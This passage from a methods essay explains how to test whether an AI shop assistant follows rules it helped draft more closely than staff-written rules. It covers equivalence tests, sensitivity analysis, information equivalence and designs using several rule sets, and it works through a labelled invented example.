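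A follow-up, *The Democracy Effect*, weights each kind of voter by its share of all participants. Applying those weights to the figures above reduces the gap from 22 points to about 13, so a little under half of the gap came from who was in the groups. The follow-up confirms that voting had an effect in the original experiment but finds none in a task where people's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This may be because a vote makes people expect others to cooperate. A single assistant applying a refund policy has no such reason to change its behaviour.

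The random override would work well with language models. The shop could ask its assistant which of two versions of each rule it prefers, then flip a coin to determine whether to honour the choice or pick a version at random. Among the cases in which the assistant received the version it preferred, the shop would compare adherence when the choice was honoured with adherence when the same version was picked at random. The text and the preference would be the same in both conditions, and only whether the choice determined the version would differ. For the choice to affect the assistant, it would need to be told the outcome or have the conversation in its context.

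### Experiments in which models write their own rules

No published experiment appears to have had a model draft its own rules, matched their content to another author's rules, and then measured adherence to both. Several experiments resemble part of this design. COCOA, for example, developed rules and a model together but measured safety instead of adherence to the rules.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that AI agents had voted for with rules imposed on them. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played three kinds of game. In one condition, they started without rules and could propose and vote on amendments every ten turns. In the other, they received a fixed constitution that a search program developed in advance. In a game about contributing tokens to a shared pool, the imposed rules did better, scoring 0.472 against 0.376.

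The imposed and self-written constitutions differed greatly in content. The imposed rules required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens each round and to pay to punish anyone who gave less. In 30 runs across the three games, agents who wrote their own rules never proposed this kind of punishment. One of their typical rules set a minimum contribution of seven tokens.

Niranjani and colleagues scored each group on productivity, survival and harm rather than adherence, and productivity depended on how much the agents contributed. A group that perfectly followed a seven-token minimum could therefore score lower than one that perfectly followed a ten-token rule. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions lost value, the order reversed, and the agents' own rules scored 0.536 against 0.477 for the imposed ones. The imposed rules still required full contributions, while the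 agents could adapt theirs to the new game. The experiment shows how well each constitution suited the game, but not whether agents are more willing to follow their own rules.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The software carries out the laws that pass, so agents can't choose whether to obey them. *MAC* (2026) has a model write rules for identifying private information, using examples of earlier mistakes, and judges the rules by how accurately the system tags such information. These rules may work well because of the feedback on errors, whichever model wrote them.

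Adding one condition to Niranjani and colleagues' simulation could test whether voting on rules affects how often agents follow them. Researchers could give the rules that one group had voted for to a second group that had taken no part in the vote, then count how often each group followed them. Both groups would run the same model from the same point in the game. They would also have exactly the same rules, so nobody would need to match the content or estimate its difficulty. The second group should also read the first group's discussion, with the speakers identified as other agents, so that both groups have the same reasons for the rules.

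## How close the match must be

Two rule sets by different authors will almost never match exactly, so the shop has to decide how much difference in content to tolerate, based on how much that difference could change adherence. A small difference in ambiguity might explain much of the five-point gap, while a large difference in coverage might explain little of it if the extra rules seldom apply.

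### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference between two groups as a match, but a small sample can hide a real difference. For example, the shop's 0.05-bit difference in ambiguity is not significant with 100 cases per set. The shop could therefore get a "match" on almost any property by testing fewer cases.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. In *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) discuss a study of turnout in Los Angeles after officials moved the polling places of millions of voters. With so much data, most differences between the groups were statistically significant, even tiny ones.

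Hartman and Hidalgo accept that researchers who hope to find an effect gain nothing by collecting less data, because a small sample makes the effect harder to find as well as an imbalance. They don't accept this defence of the usual practice for researchers who hope to show that an effect is negligible. The defence doesn't help the shop in either case, because the shop measures content and adherence on separate samples. It could miss a difference in ambiguity on 100 cases and still find a difference in adherence on 10,000 checks.

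### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test, like Liu and Gandy's test for replies, starts from the assumption that the groups differ by at least a chosen amount. Hartman and Hidalgo state the two hypotheses as:

- H₀: (μ_T − μ_C)/σ ≥ ε_U or (μ_T − μ_C)/σ ≤ ε_L
- H₁: ε_L < (μ_T − μ_C)/σ < ε_U

Here μ_T and μ_C are the means of the two groups, σ is their common standard deviation, and ε_L and ε_U are the ends of the range of differences too small to matter. If the range is symmetric, the distance from zero to either end is the *equivalence margin*.

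The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. For an observed difference d with standard error s and a margin M in the same units, the researcher calculates

t₁ = (d + M)/s and t₂ = (d − M)/s

With a large sample, the groups are equivalent at the 5% level if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. The first test rules out a true difference of −M or lower, and the second rules out a difference of M or higher. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M.

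Suppose the shop sets a margin of 0.1 bits for ambiguity. With 100 cases per set, s is 0.047, so t₁ is 3.2 but t₂ is only −1.1. The 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13 bits, so the sets fail the test. If the shop found the same difference with 1,000 cases per set, the interval would run from 0.025 to 0.075 bits. The sets would pass, even though the difference between them would be statistically significant.

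Whether a difference counts as equivalent to zero can depend on the margin. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment on how the effects of five safeguards, such as a right to appeal, change as a hiring system's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Four of the changes were equivalent to zero within the preregistered margin of ±0.05. Only two were equivalent at ±0.03, because the intervals for the other two ended at 0.0304 and 0.0323. The fifth change, for human involvement, was −0.046, which is inside the wider margin, but it did not pass the equivalence test because its interval extended to −0.067.

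Hartman and Hidalgo recommend also reporting the smallest range for which the data would support equivalence, since people will disagree about margins. For the shop's ambiguity scores, that range is ±0.13 bits with 100 cases and ±0.075 with 1,000. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) proposes reporting the same kind of figure so that readers can apply their own standard.

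Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Even if the two sets were equally ambiguous, the shop would need about 190 cases per set for an 80% chance of showing that their ambiguity matches to within ±0.1 bits. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, warn that these tests often lack the power to rule out violations large enough to matter, and suggest sensitivity analysis instead. But if an equivalence test fails, the shop at least knows that it has not yet shown a match.

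### Why similarity scores make poor margins

Hartman and Hidalgo prefer that researchers choose the margin from knowledge of their subject. As a default, they suggest 0.36 standard deviations, which *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) adopts for one of its checks. For a specific outcome, they suggest using the size of the effect, in standard deviations. An imbalance larger than that could explain the whole effect if the property and the outcome were perfectly correlated.

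For ambiguity, the default gives the shop a margin of about 0.12 bits, and the stricter method gives about 0.04. Neither margin depends on how much ambiguity affects the assistant. If adherence falls by 20 points for each additional bit, the default would accept a difference that lowers adherence by 2.4 points, almost half the gap. The stricter margin would reject a difference that lowers it by less than one point.

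Overlap and similarity scores both give a rule about gift cards as much weight as one that applies to every reply. The scale of a score is also arbitrary. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) point out that doubling the scale of a variable doubles any imbalance and halves the effect of each unit. Their product, the change in the outcome, stays the same.

Checking similarity scores against human judgement helps only if people judge the kind of similarity that matters. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) tried 130 ways of pairing Fox News articles with CNN articles. People rated 505 pairs from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that both articles covered exactly the same event. One method found 1,605 pairs with an estimated average rating of 1.4, while a method using cosine similarity between weighted word counts found 582 pairs with an estimated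 average of 7.1. A model that combined several similarity scores predicted the ratings of new pairs with a correlation of 0.94.

Mozer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of text and advise researchers to run their own human evaluations. The shop also has reason to be cautious because cosine similarity often fails to distinguish a rule from its opposite. A cut-off that identifies articles about the same event may therefore be of little use in judging whether two rules lead to the same adherence.

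### Converting differences into points of adherence

The shop can put every difference on one scale by estimating how many points of adherence it is worth. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the bias from an omitted variable as its "impact times its imbalance". For several properties, the total is

bias = Σ γₖ × δₖ

where δₖ is the difference between sets A and B in property k, and γₖ is the change in adherence for each unit of that property. Adding up the points also avoids a limitation of testing one property at a time. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to extend Hartman and Hidalgo's tests to an overall measure of balance.

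The shop can measure δ by comparing the two sets, but it has to estimate γ within a single authorship process. If it used the gap between A and B to estimate the effect of ambiguity, any effect of authorship would be included. Instead, staff can edit set B in three ways and test the assistant on each version:

- They add eight obligations from another company's rules and score only the original ones. Adherence falls by 2.4 points, or 0.3 per obligation.
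- They clarify several rules without changing the readers' majority verdicts. Mean ambiguity falls by 0.1 bits and adherence rises by 2 points, or 20 points per bit.
- They resolve two conflicts. Adherence rises by 1 point, or 0.5 per conflict.

These results are invented. In a real test, the shop should make each edit to several wordings of set B and compare each edited text with its unedited version. If it compared ten edited texts with ten unrelated wordings, wording alone could produce a difference of 2.6 points, more than any of the three effects.

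Suppose the gap is still five points when the shop scores only the 22 shared obligations and averages over ten wordings of each set. The table shows how much of that gap the measured differences explain.

| Property | Set A minus set B | Effect on adherence | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | +4 | −0.3 points each | −1.2 points |
| Ambiguity | −0.05 bits | −20 points per bit | +1.0 point |
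| Conflicts | −1 | −0.5 points each | +0.5 points |
| Total | | | +0.3 points |

The calculation assumes that the effects are roughly linear and add up, which may not be true. For example, adding obligations can create new conflicts, and the shop would then count the same harm twice. The shop could check whether the effects add up by making all three edits to one text and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects. It could also repeat the edits on set A to see whether the effects are similar there.

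The effect the shop wants to estimate determines which differences it should subtract. For the total effect, it should subtract only those settled before drafting began. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, similarly advise against adjusting for features that the treatment itself produces. For a related reason, when Mozer and colleagues compared political slant at 13 news outlets, they matched articles only on nouns and verbs, to avoid matching on the slanted language they wanted to measure.

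### Does the five-point gap survive?

If differences in content account for less than 2.4 points (5 − 2.6) of a five-point gap, the rest of the gap exceeds the noise range of ±2.6 points, so the shop can use 2.4 points as its equivalence margin. It should set the margin before the main test, based on the smallest gap that would persuade it to change how it drafts rules. If the sets differed in only one respect, they could differ by up to eight obligations, 0.12 bits of ambiguity or almost five conflicts and stay within the margin.

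The measured differences favour set A by 0.3 points, which leaves a *residual difference* of 4.7 points, well outside the noise range. In the worst case, all three differences would favour set A, for a total of 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.7 points. That would leave a residual difference of 2.3 points, which wording alone could explain.

The worst case counts the extra obligations as a help to set A, even though the shop's own test found that they lower adherence, because estimated directions can be wrong. Conflicts are an example. The shop estimated that they raise A's lead by half a point, but that figure is an average over the conflicts it resolved. By the earlier calculation, which counted how often each set's conflicts arise, they lower the lead by a point. With that figure, the net correction becomes −1.2 points and the residual difference grows to 6.2. The worst case becomes 3.2 points, leaving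 1.8.

A reasonable rule is to use the net correction if the shop has established the direction of each effect on its own assistant, and the worst case if it has taken the effects from other models or the effects' confidence intervals include zero. The shop should choose between them before it sees the gap, because the result here depends on that choice.

The estimated effects also have margins of error. Suppose these are ±0.2 points per obligation, ±12 points per bit and ±0.4 points per conflict. The three contributions are then −1.2 ± 0.8, 1.0 ± 0.6 and 0.5 ± 0.4 points. If the errors are independent, the total is 0.3 ± 1.1 points. Its 90% interval, −0.6 to 1.2, is within the equivalence margin of 2.4 points, so the sets pass an equivalence test on the measured properties combined. Including the noise from wording, the residual difference is 4.7 ± 2.8 points.

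The ambiguity scores are also estimates. With 350 cases per set, the difference of 0.05 bits has a margin of error of about ±0.05, which widens the range for the residual difference to ±3.0. A stricter approach is to set every effect to the end of its interval that most favours set A. With the margins above, the correction is then −0.4 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.1 points, and the remaining 2.9 points are only just outside the noise range.

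By the net rule, the differences the shop measured are unlikely to explain the gap. The shop still can't credit the gap to authorship, because the rule sets may differ in ways it did not measure.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The estimated effect of injury on support for peace was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people in the centre of a village may have been more likely to be injured and may also have held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to have lived in the centre, living there would have to raise support for peace by about 0.4 to explain the whole effect. Someone who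 knows these villages can judge whether that is plausible.

For the shop, a hidden difference worth 4.7 − 2.6 = 2.1 points would bring the gap within the noise range. Suppose the share of rules that come with reasons is 40 percentage points higher in set A than in set B. Reasons could then overturn the result only if adding them to every rule raised adherence by more than five points (2.1/0.4). That seems unlikely for rules in a prompt, because adding a reason made no significant difference for coding agents.

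*sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) describes how to compare a hidden variable with a measured one. Here, the hidden difference would have to contribute about twice as much as the difference in ambiguity. Such comparisons can help, but *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that researchers usually still have to judge directly how large a bias is plausible.

In the invented example, the unrelated models' scores are more direct evidence. Those models scored three points higher on set A, but the measured differences predict only 0.3 points of that. The other 2.7 points suggest that something unmeasured makes set A easier, and they exceed the 2.1 points needed to overturn the result. The estimate is rough, because obligations and ambiguity may affect those models differently, but it is strong enough that the shop should not credit the difference to authorship.

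Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single figure, the robustness value:

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

Here t is the t-value of the estimated effect and df is the regression's degrees of freedom. A hidden variable can reduce the estimate to zero if it explains at least this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, but not if it explains less than this share of both.

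With ten wordings of each set and a standard deviation of 3 points, the five-point gap has a t-value of 3.7 and 18 degrees of freedom, so the robustness value is 57%. This value means little for a single pair of rule sets, because all ten wordings within each set share the same content. A hidden difference in content between the sets therefore explains 100% of the variation in authorship, and no regression on these texts can separate the effect of content from that of authorship.

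More data from the same texts would not help. Cinelli and colleagues observe that standard errors shrink as a sample grows, but the bias from an omitted variable stays the same.

### When changing one thing changes another

The sentence "You helped write these rules" may convey more than authorship, such as that the rules are new or that the shop trusts the assistant to make exceptions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem in people in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if people who read them form different beliefs about the feature of interest but the same beliefs about the background.

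Researchers asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and randomly described it as a democracy or not. People who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. In the basic version of the experiment, all ten background beliefs the researchers measured differed significantly between the groups.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling people that the situation was general and not about a specific country had little effect. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced but seldom removed the differences in beliefs about these and closely related traits, and it left large differences in beliefs about religion and oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the country's government. An assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, and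 democracy continued if the president survived, while the army took over if the president died.

The second remedy resembles matching rule sets on a list of properties, which may leave other properties unmatched. The third suggests a better way to test statements about authorship. The shop could flip a coin to decide whether the assistant or the staff draft a rule set, and describe the coin flip and its result in the prompt. It could then ask the assistant about matters that authorship shouldn't affect, such as whether refunds need a manager's approval. If the answers differ depending on how the coin landed, the assistant is inferring more from the statement than who wrote the rules.

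Even a random draw can convey unwanted information. In another experiment, people read that a firm allocated free childcare places by lottery. Winning a place still changed their beliefs about the firm, possibly because winners assumed there were many places.

### Why one pair of texts is not enough

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers who want to measure the effect of one feature of a text can usually randomise only which whole text each person reads. Their estimate is sound only if the other features that affect the response are unrelated to the one being studied.

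In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, negative political advertisements lower turnout by 8 points on average. If fewer of the negative advertisements discuss policy, and discussing policy raises turnout, a simple comparison shows a drop of 10.7 points. Assigning the advertisements to voters at random doesn't fix this, because the imbalance is in the advertisements.

Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to use many texts for each condition, which is rare. Of the 29 survey experiments with text that they reviewed in two leading political science journals, 97% used only one text per condition. In their own experiment, some participants read one of 100 texts describing a US commitment to Hong Kong. This raised support for helping protesters there by 5.2 points out of 100, and by 2.7 points in a replication. Dates in some of the texts might also have influenced people. Because the other texts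 had no dates, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for this, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

Rewordings of one draft can't take the place of several rule sets. To make a general claim about drafting with the model, the shop has to know how much rule sets from the same process differ. Suppose their true adherence has a standard deviation of 4 points, in addition to the 3 points from wording. If the two processes are equally good on average, the gap should fall within these ranges 95% of the time:

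| Texts tested (20 in total) | Range |
|---|---|
| One rule set per process, ten wordings of each | ±11.4 points |
| Ten rule sets per process, one wording of each | ±4.4 points |

The first design can show that set A does better than set B, but a five-point gap would be weak evidence that the two processes differ. The second design uses the same number of texts and could detect such a difference, though not reliably. The shop would need about 16 rule sets per process to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

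The rule sets also need to be independent. Ten drafts by one employee would share that person's habits, so the shop should involve several people and start a new session with the model for each draft. It should give everyone the same brief and assign people to the two processes at random. With enough rule sets, the shop can then estimate the total effect of the process by comparing them on common checks, without matching, because the remaining systematic differences come from the process. Matching is still necessary to find out whether authorship matters apart from the measured content.

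Having several rule sets from each process also makes statistical adjustment possible, because a property such as ambiguity can then vary within each process. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) use a language model's internal representation of each text to adjust even for features that researchers haven't listed. Such methods still need similar texts from both processes. If every set drafted with the model gave reasons and no staff set did, no adjustment could separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the process.

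### The order of steps

The shop can avoid choosing methods to suit the result by writing down the following steps, and the decisions in them, before it starts.

1. State which effect to estimate: the total effect of the process, or the effect that remains after accounting for measured content. List the properties to subtract.
2. Set the smallest difference in adherence that would change the shop's decision, and choose between the net and worst-case rules.
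3. Write the brief, assign people to processes at random and collect several rule sets from each process. If only one pair exists, limit the claim to those two texts.
4. Remove signs of authorship, split the rules into obligations and code them. Measure overlap, ambiguity and conflict with coders and reader models that had no part in the drafting.
5. Reword each set and discard versions that change a requirement. Freeze the texts, the common checks and the judge's instructions.
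6. Edit rule sets within one process to estimate how much each property affects adherence, using conversations that will not appear in the main test.
7. Estimate the noise from wording on those same conversations and subtract it from the smallest difference that matters. The result is the equivalence margin.
8. Convert the measured differences into points, and test whether their total is within the margin. If it isn't, revise the texts or collect more data now, and repeat the earlier checks on any text that changes.
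9. Run the main test on the assistant and on unrelated models, with the same conversations and judge.
10. Subtract the correction chosen in advance and compare the residual difference with the noise range and with the unrelated models' gap.
11. Calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn the result. Publish this figure with the texts, the uncorrected gap and the results under both rules.
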